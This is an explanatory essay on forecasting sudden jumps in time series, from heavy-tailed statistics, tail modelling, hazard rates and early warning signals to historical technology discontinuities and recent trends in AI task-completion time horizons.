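With normal changes a and b, the probability density of the pair is proportional to e^(−(a² + b²)/2). The squares add up to 32 for the even split and 64 for the single jump, so the even split is e^16, or about 9 million, times as likely. With the heavy-tailed changes, the density is proportional to

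1 / [(1 + a²)² × (1 + b²)²].

That gives 1/83,521 for the even split and 1/4,225 for the single jump. The single jump is now about 20 times as likely.

Halfway through the rise, the normal series has probably gone up by about 4, so a forecaster who extends that trend correctly predicts a total rise of about 8. The heavy-tailed series has probably either not moved or already jumped by 8. Extending its trend gives a forecast of either zero, which misses the jump, or 16, which includes a second jump that doesn't happen.

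This comparison overstates how well trend extrapolation performs, because it includes only cases in which the extreme outcome occurred. When changes are independent, a first step of 4 does not help predict the second, and most series that rise by 4 in one month will not rise by 4 in the next. The level is a more useful warning, since a series that has already risen by 4 is halfway to 8. In the normal case, that first step raises the chance of ending above 8 from below one in 100 million to 0.003%, which is thousands of times higher. In the heavy-tailed case, a flat first month *lowers* the chance from about 0.09% to 0.04%, since only one month remains in which the jump could come, so the last reading before a disaster may give no sign of danger.

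Mathematicians call the general result the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) gives a version for n independent quantities that share one "subexponential" distribution. As the threshold x rises, the chance that their sum exceeds x becomes practically the same as the chance that the largest of them does:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) ≈ n × P(X₁ > x).

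The factor n is there because any of the n steps could be the big one. Subexponential distributions include those with power-law tails, such as the Student t. According to *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018), they also include some with thinner tails, such as stretched exponentials.

Large sums of light-tailed quantities more often come from similar contributions by each part, but *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that a single part can still dominate.

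The principle holds for a fixed number of steps and a very high threshold. Over 100 months of the heavy-tailed changes, a total rise of 20 is only two standard deviations of the sum and has a chance of roughly 2%. The chance that at least one month rises by 20 is about 0.3%, so most total rises of this size build up gradually. The principle can also fail when the changes are dependent. If the second change always equals the first, a rise of 8 over two steps can only be two steps of 4. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence is possible before the principle fails, and includes a case in which single jumps explain only some of the extremes.

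Extrapolating a trend is even less helpful when the series drifts downward. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks with heavy-tailed steps, explains that such a walk typically reaches a high level by following its average path until one jump carries it over. If the average path slopes down, a trend line fitted just before the jump points down when the walk is about to go up.

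### Extrapolating the tail itself

A forecaster can also model the tail separately from the middle. The usual method starts with a high threshold u and keeps only the amounts by which past values exceeded it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions and a high enough threshold, these excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > u + z, given Y > u) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

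The scale σ reflects the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail (for a Student t with three degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/3). At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), which gives a thin tail. A negative ξ gives values an upper limit of u − σ/ξ.

Suppose the price of grain in a hypothetical market rose by more than 10% in 10 of the past 200 months, and that the fitted values are σ = 4 percentage points and ξ = 0.3. The chance that the price rises by more than 30% in a given month is the chance of exceeding 10% times the chance of going a further 20 points:

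(10/200) × (1 + 0.3 × 20/4)^(−1/0.3) = 0.05 × 0.047 = 0.24%.

That is about once in 35 years, estimated from a record of less than 17 years. Unlike sampling from past monthly changes, the method can assign a probability to a rise larger than any on record.

But the answer depends heavily on ξ, and ten excesses reveal little about it. In large samples the standard error of the estimate is (1 + ξ)/√n, which here would be about 0.4. Keeping σ at 4, a shift of one standard error in either direction changes the result enormously:

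| Shape ξ | Monthly chance of a rise above 30% | Average time between such rises |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.005% | 1,700 years |
| 0 | 0.03% | 250 years |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 35 years |
| 0.7 | 0.58% | 14 years |

Lowering the threshold would supply more data, but it would also include ordinary price rises, which the theorem does not cover and which may be uninformative about extreme ones.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, applied a closely related Pareto formula to US growth from 1893 to 2016 and let the heaviness of the tail depend on current growth and financial stress. They had found that the two steps of the original growth-at-risk method were inconsistent. The first fits straight lines to the percentiles, which implies an equally heavy tail in all conditions, while the second fits curves whose tails vary in heaviness.

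For each of 488 quarters, the old and new methods each produced a forecast range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of growth a year ahead. Actual growth should have fallen outside that range in about 49 quarters. It did so in 48 with the new method and in only 27 with the old one, so the old ranges were too wide. Extrapolating a tail can therefore exaggerate risks as well as understate them.

The two methods differed most in a crisis. For a year with median growth but financial stress as high as in late 2008, the old method estimated the 5th percentile of next year's growth at −10.2%, and the new one estimated it at −4.6%. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang regard −10.2% as implausible because the worst growth on record was −7.2%. That comparison is weaker evidence than the count of misses, because stress like that of 2008 is rare and the record contains few occasions when growth could have fallen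 that far.

Structural breaks are harder to deal with. The theory behind the new method assumes a process that does not change over time, but US growth swung far more widely before 1945 than afterwards. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang acknowledge this tension. Fitting the tail to the full record mixes data from two quite different economies, while using only the years since 1945 leaves out the Great Depression, and with it much of the evidence about extremes.

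### Trends that overshoot

Extrapolating a trend can also fail by predicting extremes that never happen. Epidemics are the clearest example because cases grow almost exponentially at first and then decline. In this hypothetical outbreak, the trend forecast is the latest weekly count multiplied by its ratio to the previous week's count.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
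| Actual cases | 100 | 200 | 380 | 620 | 780 | 700 | 480 | 270 |
| No-change forecast | – | 100 | 200 | 380 | 620 | 780 | 700 | 480 |
| Trend forecast | – | – | 400 | 722 | 1,012 | 981 | 628 | 329 |

The no-change forecast is too low until the peak and too high after it. The trend forecast is too high every week, even while cases are rising, because the weekly growth factor keeps shrinking. Early on, the trend forecast is still more accurate, but it loses this advantage at the peak, and its errors grow rapidly over longer horizons. In week 4 the growth factor is 1.63, so extending it for four weeks gives a forecast of about 4,400 cases for week 8. The no-change forecast is 620, and the actual number is 270.

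An epidemic's growth slows because the disease runs out of people to infect or because people change their behaviour. A model can include a ceiling to account for this, but early data contain little information about where the ceiling is. On a standard S-curve with ceiling K, a total of y grows at the proportional rate r(1 − y/K), so the rate has fallen by only 1% when the total reaches 1% of the ceiling, and by 10% when it reaches 10%. Noise in weekly counts can easily hide a change that small, so an exponential curve and an S-curve fit about equally well until the epidemic is well advanced. Trend lines for AI capabilities could hide a coming plateau in the same way.

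In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated by extrapolation that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by the following January without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The two countries reported fewer than 25,000 over the entire epidemic. The estimate described what would happen if nothing changed, but foreign aid arrived and communities changed how they buried their dead. The size of the estimate may have helped to bring in that aid, just as a famine projection can help to prevent a famine.

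Human forecasters also struggle with turning points. *FluSight Challenge 2023/24 Winners*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes weekly predictions of when flu hospitalisations would peak in ten US states and how high the peak would be. Early in the season, the median forecast of the peak's height was too low. In the combined forecast that gave more weight to people with better records, the median peak date was too late and approached the true date only after the peak had passed.

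## How to put a probability on a severe change

Suppose forecasters give one country a 60% chance of 2 conflict deaths next month and a 40% chance of none. They give a second country a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Both forecasts average 1.2 deaths. The second country looks safer if we compare only the most likely outcomes, because its most likely outcome is no deaths instead of two. Only the whole distribution shows its 1% risk of heavy fighting. Hegre and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain why they asked competitors for probabilities.

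A forecaster can include such a risk and still keep the no-change forecast as the centre of the distribution.

### Adding jumps to a no-change forecast

The forecast needs a spread for ordinary months, a hazard rate and a distribution of jump sizes. The hazard rate, h, is the probability that a jump occurs in the next period, given that none has occurred yet. The chance that the next value is at most x is then

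(1 − h) × B(x) + h × J(x),

where B(x) is the chance of a value up to x in an ordinary month, and J(x) is the same chance after a jump.

In the aid agency's hypothetical district, the figure in month 7 was 11% of households, and the range for month 8 based on past changes was 9% to 13%. Suppose a jump has a 3% chance of happening each month and is equally likely to add 10, 20 or 30 percentage points.

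| Outcome in month 8 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13, no jump | 97% |
| About 21 | 1% |
| About 31 | 1% |
| About 41 | 1% |

The forecast is still centred on 11, and its average rises only to 11.6. But the chance of a severe outcome, 30 or higher, is now 2% instead of zero.

For longer horizons, the forecaster repeats the draw for each month, starting from the last simulated value. At a 3% hazard, the chance of at least one jump within a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%. After 23 months, a jump is more likely than not to have happened, even though no change is the most likely outcome in each month.

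The same method works during a crisis, using the chance that the crisis ends. If a war has a 5% chance of ending each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting another year. A no-change forecast that projects this month's deaths through the whole year leaves out the 46% chance that the war ends sooner.

Adding a hazard improves accuracy only if the estimate is roughly right. If the true chance of a jump is h and the forecaster states q, the average Brier score (lower is better) is

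h − 2hq + q².

If the true hazard is h, a forecaster who ignores jumps has an average score of h, and stating a hazard of q improves on that only when q is less than 2h. With a true hazard of 3%, ignoring jumps scores 0.03 and stating 3% scores 0.0291, which is barely better. Stating 10% scores 0.034, which is worse than ignoring jumps. Stating a correct small hazard therefore improves the average score very little, even when that hazard matters a great deal to the people making decisions.

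### Estimating the hazard from few events or none

The obvious estimate of the probability of a jump is the share of past periods that had one, which is zero if the record contains no jumps. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning from the medical literature that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

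Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, show how often this problem arises. They sorted each month since 1990 in 191 countries into peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. In 105 of the countries, either more than 99% of months were peaceful or fewer than five were not peaceful. Sweden had no conflict, and a model fitted to its own record gave peace a probability of 100%, both after 6 peaceful months and after 420.

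Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from around 1800, avoids a zero. After S events in T periods, it estimates the chance of an event in the next period as

(S + 1) / (T + 2).

With no events in 20 periods, the rule gives a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. It assumes that the hazard is constant and that, before any data, every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A longer peace does lower the estimate. For a country like Sweden, it falls from 12.5% after 6 peaceful months to 0.2% after 420.

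The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a single estimate. If the hazard is p, the chance of seeing 20 quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 14%, and it is lower for any higher hazard. The usual approximation of the limit is 3 divided by the number of periods, here 15%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives this approximation in a general form. Twenty quiet periods are therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to roughly one event every seven periods.

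#### The choice of time unit

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a period is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If a period is a year, the rule gives 10/21, or 48%, for the same decade. They propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next t years is

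t / (T + t),

which is 50% here.

The choice of rule matters less when there are more past events to use. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With only the latest three such earthquakes as data, their method gave 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly periods gave 76%. With the 14 since 1906, their method gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly periods gave about 60%.

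#### Reference classes

A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule starts every new risk at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that in 2003 the rule would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. Anyone who knew how rarely modern buildings collapse could have done better. The essay recommends replacing 1/(N + 2), Laplace's estimate after N quiet periods, with

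1 / (N + M + 2),

where M makes the estimate for the first period agree with a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a similar adjustment that starts from a "first-trial probability".

Suppose districts like the agency's had 30 jumps in 1,000 district-months, or 3%. Since 3% is about 1/33, M is 31. The estimate after the district's seven quiet months is then 1/40, or 2.5%. Laplace's rule would give 1/9, or 11%. If the true hazard is 3%, a forecast of 11% is so much too high that the plain no-change forecast would have the better Brier score.

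For 20 quiet periods, the methods give:

| Method | Hazard per period |
|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0% |
| Reference class with a 3% hazard | 1/53 = 1.9% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/22 = 4.5% |
| Rule of three, 95% upper limit | 3/20 = 15% |

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. In the earlier example of failed rains, a collapse had a 5% chance in an average month but a 50% chance after the rains failed. A narrow class is more relevant but contains fewer events, so its estimate is noisier. Philosophers and statisticians still argue over whether a quiet record justifies a probability at all. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) reviews criticisms of the reasoning behind Laplace's rule and offers an alternative based on degrees of possibility. I expect the reference class to matter more than this dispute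 for an agency that has to choose a number.

### Methods from conflict forecasting

#### Two-stage models

Forecasters of war face the same problem on a large scale. The two-stage models of Mittermaier and colleagues use all months to estimate the chance of any deaths, but only months with violence to estimate the number of deaths. The first stage gives the hazard and the second gives the jump sizes, with zero deaths as the no-change outcome.

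The models express each forecast as 1,000 possible outcomes. If the first stage gives a 4% chance of deaths, 40 of the outcomes come from the second stage and the other 960 are zeros. Multiplying the 4% chance by an expected toll of, say, 50 deaths would give a forecast of 2 deaths and hide the risk again. In tests, keeping the chance and the toll separate also worked better than multiplying them.

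In the VIEWS competition's live test, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, these models ranked first among the entries for small map squares. They still missed some outbreaks. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, they put the chance of no deaths above 99% for a month that had many. They also raised false alarms, typically in quiet squares close to active fighting. The models identified the dangerous area but not which square would be hit.

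#### Sampling from past values

The VIEWS benchmark based on a country's last 12 months also gives both a chance of deaths and a set of possible death tolls. If 3 of those months had deaths, the forecast chance of deaths next month is 25%, and the possible tolls are the three recorded ones. In February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that this benchmark was leading the live rankings for both countries and map squares.

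The method gives an outbreak zero probability in a country whose last 12 months were peaceful, because every value in the pool is zero. A wider pool can solve this. For map squares, one version adds the eight neighbouring squares, which gives 108 past values instead of 12. The neighbours act as a reference class, so fighting in any of them gives a peaceful square some risk.

#### Separate intervals for low and high outcomes

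Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of a model's past errors, and Manokhin's method does this for no-change forecasts. When most outcomes are zero, such an interval can reach its coverage target and still be useless for warnings. Suppose a model forecast almost no deaths in each of 100 country-months. In 90 of them nobody died and the errors were below 1, while in the other 10 they ranged from 5 to 80. An interval that extends 1 death from the forecast covers 90% of the outcomes but misses every violent month.

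Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, found a milder form of this problem in data for 2000–2022, where the deadliest 1% of country-months accounted for nearly three quarters of all deaths. They address it by calibrating separately for different ranges of outcomes. To decide whether an interval should include 30 deaths, the method compares the distance between 30 and the forecast only with errors from past months that had similar tolls.

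| Method, with a target of 90% | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal intervals | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Separate calibration for zero and non-zero | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The separately calibrated intervals are wider and can have gaps. For example, one might include zero and 20 to 60 deaths but nothing in between. Randahl and colleagues assigned months to fitting and testing at random, which makes the test easier than forecasting the future. They reported similar results when they kept the months in order, although coverage was then slightly too low in the tails.

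These intervals show which death tolls are plausible, but they do not give a hazard rate. The method guarantees 90% coverage of violent months however rare they are, so an interval may include 60 deaths even for a country with a one-in-a-thousand chance of any violence. Basarkar and colleagues found a related problem with their conformal forecasts of peace and war. The forecasts came close to their targets in the 86 countries with enough conflict in their records, but for Sweden they included many implausible sequences of conflict, and 420 months of peace narrowed them barely more than 6 months did. A planner who needs to know how likely violence is would do better with a two-stage model.

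### Warning signs

A constant hazard is a crude assumption because the risk varies from month to month. Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for general signs that a system is close to a tipping point, beyond which it shifts abruptly to a different state. The best-known sign is critical slowing down. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains that as a system approaches certain tipping points, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Neighbouring values therefore become more correlated, and the variance rises because the effects of the disturbances accumulate.

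This makes no-change forecasts look most accurate just before they fail. Suppose a fraction r of each departure from the average remains after one period, and new shocks have a variance of 1. The variance of the series is then 1/(1 − r²), so by the formula for a stationary series, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 2/(1 + r). The lowest possible mean squared error is 1.

| Correlation r | Error of the long-run average | Error of no-change |
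|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.005 |

As the system loses stability, the no-change forecast goes from being as accurate as a forecast of the long-run average to being almost perfect. A forecaster who chose a method by its recent accuracy would trust no-change most right before the shift.

#### How often the signs mislead

Rising correlation would be a useful alarm if it appeared reliably before shifts and rarely at other times, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested it on honey bee colonies. In mathematical models of a colony, slowing down preceded collapse, but detecting it took longer records and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the signs appeared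 but barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still weakly.

Results from other ecosystems vary. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, finds the strongest evidence in shallow lakes and only weak, inconsistent evidence in coral reefs. But O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that *early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

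There are good theoretical reasons to expect both misses and false alarms. A sudden shock or a run of bad luck can push a system into a new state with no earlier loss of stability to detect. Even before a gradual shift, the usual signs may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). False alarms can arise because correlation and variance also rise when outside disturbances change (*Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, 2026). In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show warning signs but have no tipping point.

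Studies that examine only known collapses cannot reveal these false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare relying on such studies to a prosecutor's argument that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), reports that when chance alone drives a system far from its usual state, variance also rises along the way. Someone who selected such cases afterwards would therefore see an apparent warning sign, even though the rising variance had not predicted the change.

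Suppose 30 of 1,000 districts are about to collapse. A warning sign appears in 90% of those districts and in 30% of the others.

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No collapse | 291 | 679 | 970 |
| Total | 318 | 682 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 318 districts with the sign collapse, or 8.5%, so more than nine in ten warnings are false. Someone who studied only the collapses would miss this, because they would see only that the sign preceded nine out of ten. The sign is still informative, since it raises the hazard from 3% to 8.5% and its absence lowers the hazard to 0.4%. Whether 8.5% is high enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting.

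### When to act

Let C be the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would avoid if the severe change came. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Not preparing costs an extra L with probability p, or pL on average. Preparation is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means

p > C / L.

L includes only avoidable losses. If a famine would cause $50 million of harm and early food deliveries would prevent $10 million of it, L is $10 million.

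Some warning systems use thresholds that do not fit their stated aims. Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, describes a commercial system that estimates the risk of food crises from data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, prices and hunger. It issues its highest alert when the chance of an emergency (phase 4 or worse) reaches 50%, or when at least three kinds of data are unusually bad at once. Pedersen justifies these thresholds by saying that a missed warning is worse than a false alarm. But under the cost-loss rule, a 50% threshold is right only if preparing costs half of the loss it avoids, which makes a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If misses are much worse, the threshold should be much lower. The second trigger may catch some emergencies that the 50% threshold would miss, but the paper's only test against past events used four disasters that Pedersen already knew about when setting the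 system's weights.

In the agency's district, a forecaster can be right to expect no change even though a decision-maker is right to prepare for one. Stocking the district's warehouses for a year costs $1 million and would avoid $10 million of harm in a severe collapse, so it is worth doing if the chance of a severe collapse that year is above 10%. The chance of a jump is 3% a month, and two thirds of jumps are large enough to be severe, so the chance of a severe jump is 2% a month. Over the year it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, which is above the threshold.

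The forecaster's best single guess for every month is still 11%, and the year has a 78% chance of passing without a severe jump. The agency should stock the warehouses anyway, because it expects to avoid about $2.2 million of harm by spending $1 million. In 100 such districts, it would spend $100 million and avoid about $220 million of harm, although about 78 of the districts would not need the food.

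The agency does not need to know the hazard precisely to decide whether to stock the warehouses. Stocking them is worthwhile if the monthly hazard of a jump is above about 1.3%, and the estimate from the reference class is well above that, at 2.5%. The 20 months without a jump would not be enough to decide on their own, because they are compatible with hazards both above and below 1.3%.

False alarms may also have a cost beyond the wasted food, because donors and local officials may stop responding. If each false alarm does F of further harm, the threshold becomes

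(C + F) / (L + F).

With F at $500,000, it rises from 10% to about 14%, and the agency should still prepare.

The decision also depends on how quickly food can reach the district. If it could arrive within days of a collapse, stocking it a year ahead would avoid much less harm, so L would be smaller and the threshold higher. If deliveries take three months, the agency has to act while the latest figure is still 11% and the no-change forecast is still the best guess.

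## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and how often jumps occur

Sudden jumps are harder to identify in AI capabilities than in hunger, which an aid agency measures on the same scale every month. AI researchers have to replace their tests when the tests become too easy for new systems, and a surprisingly high score can have several causes, each with a different implication for the next score.

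Suppose the best AI system can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this time has been doubling every six months. The table shows four ways the next result could look like a jump.

| | January | July | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| One-off jump in level | 1 hour | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Lasting change in growth rate | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
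| Gap between releases | 1 hour in public, 4 hours in the laboratory | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Threshold effect, in a two-hour test scored pass or fail | 1 hour, fails | 2 hours, passes | 4 hours, passes |

Three of these rows have the same public results in January and July. After a one-off jump, growth continues at the old rate from a higher level. After a lasting change in growth rate, capability keeps rising eightfold every six months. With a gap between releases, progress was steady, but the developer kept its four-hour system private, so outsiders saw three doublings at once. In the threshold row, the system improved exactly on schedule and only the test result changed suddenly.

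### Years of progress delivered at once

One way to size a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies by a research group interested in whether AI will advance abruptly. It counts how many years early the new level arrived:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the previous value.

In the study's example, a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value fell outside it.

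When growth is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings. If a measure doubles every seven months, an eightfold rise in one release is three doublings, or 21 months of progress. If the previous record was two months old, the discontinuity is 19 months. That is less than a sixth of the ten-year minimum, though people who use AI systems would find the jump striking. Ten years of progress would take about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold rise. A system that could do 12-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks requiring about 870 years of full-time human work.

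The same eightfold rise would count as a much larger jump in a slow field. The power of explosives relative to their weight had doubled roughly every 500 years in the thousand years before 1945, so an eightfold rise would have equaled about 1,500 years of progress. The measure shows how badly a trend line would have failed, which doesn't tell us how much the world changed. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak reassurance, because a two-year jump could be disruptive in a field that moves this fast.

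The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier data better. Sempere found the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* when measuring the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a linear trend through the earlier records, but 27.5 years ahead of an exponential one.

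### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | What changed | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from about 13 metres to 62.5 | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size, about five times the previous record by weight | About 400 |
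| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message, from over a week to hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same measure, after the first cable had failed | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object, from about 1 mile to 25 | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed, about four times that of the fastest liner | 351 |
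| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight, from about 2 times TNT to 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 kelvin to over 90 | 140 |

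Several of these events fit more than one row of the earlier table. The superconductor was both a jump in level and the start of faster growth, since the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The transatlantic flight was a threshold effect, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a ballistic missile that can cross an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour.

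The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* seem to have resulted more from unusual decisions than from breakthroughs. Germany wanted a weapon that would frighten Parisians, even if it was inaccurate and fired only a small shell. The ship's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, apparently built it without enough demand to fill it. An AI developer could likewise produce a jump without any new idea by spending far more than its rivals.

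#### How common such jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. It would be a mistake to apply this 32% rate to AI, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They acknowledge this and describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Judging forecasts only on disasters creates the same problem. However, the researchers covered some trends for only short periods, so they may have missed jumps outside those years, which could make the rate too low.

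Sempere later tried to avoid this selection effect by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Sempere rated the jump as big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%). If a third of those held up under a detailed check, which is a guess, about 8% of technologies would have a large, robust jump at some point, a quarter of the rate in the AI Impacts sample.

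These ratings are rough because they mostly came from reading encyclopedia articles. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts' data confirmed a discontinuity in three. If three in seven of Sempere's 12 big jumps are real, about 10% of the 50 technologies had one. The two checks agree fairly well, but eight cases is a very small sample.

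The yearly risk is lower still. Technologies that jumped did so an average of 88 years after they began, or after 1750 if they were older, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. Since only 10% of technologies jump at all, the chance for any given technology is 0.1% a year. Sempere put the chance higher for AI, at about 30% overall and 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps, and called this adjustment a matter of judgement.

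Earlier AI progress shows little sign of jumps on this scale. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to switch to deep learning. The comparison for AlexNet used only two earlier years of contest results, so the trend was barely established. Still, AlexNet shows that an event can change the direction of a field without being a large discontinuity on the obvious measure.

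### How long a task AI can do

The best-known record of recent AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR tests each system on many software tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

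The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the GPT-6 Astra figure from METR's November update.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
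| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (when tested) | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | About September 2026 | About a working week |

The time horizon's doubling time was about six months from GPT-4 to o1, under four months from o1 to GPT-5, and three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of seven months for the original trend and 3.5 months for more recent models.

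This is a change in growth rate, which barely shows up in the discontinuity measure. If a developer releases a model every two months and the growth rate has doubled, each release delivers four months of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of two months. After two years, however, the horizon will have grown about 116-fold instead of 11-fold, a tenfold difference that a forecaster watching only for jumps would have missed.

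#### The error bars

The result for Opus 4.6 was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The interval of 5 to 66 hours makes the size of this lead hard to judge. Opus 4.6 could have been slightly behind GPT-5.2's estimated 6 hours or at 11 times that figure, a gap equal to two years of progress at the original seven-month pace. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was uncertain too. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

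The upper end is so high because the test had too few difficult tasks. METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The shortage was worse for Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR declined to give precise estimates beyond that length.

Other estimates of the same jump vary widely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's score on a broad capability index into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6, or 2.86 doublings. METR measured the horizon directly and reported a minimum of 16 hours, which would be less than half a doubling, and an upper limit of 55. If GPT-6 Astra managed about 40 hours in September, the horizon had doubled about every four months since February, so the spring estimate of 87 hours was probably too high.

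That comparison also has a weakness, because METR added much longer tasks to the test before the November update. Costa (2026) examined an earlier change of version in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, using seven systems that METR had scored on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A series that doubled every seven months on the old version would therefore have appeared to double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. Joining the two series end to end would have shown an acceleration that came partly from the change of test.

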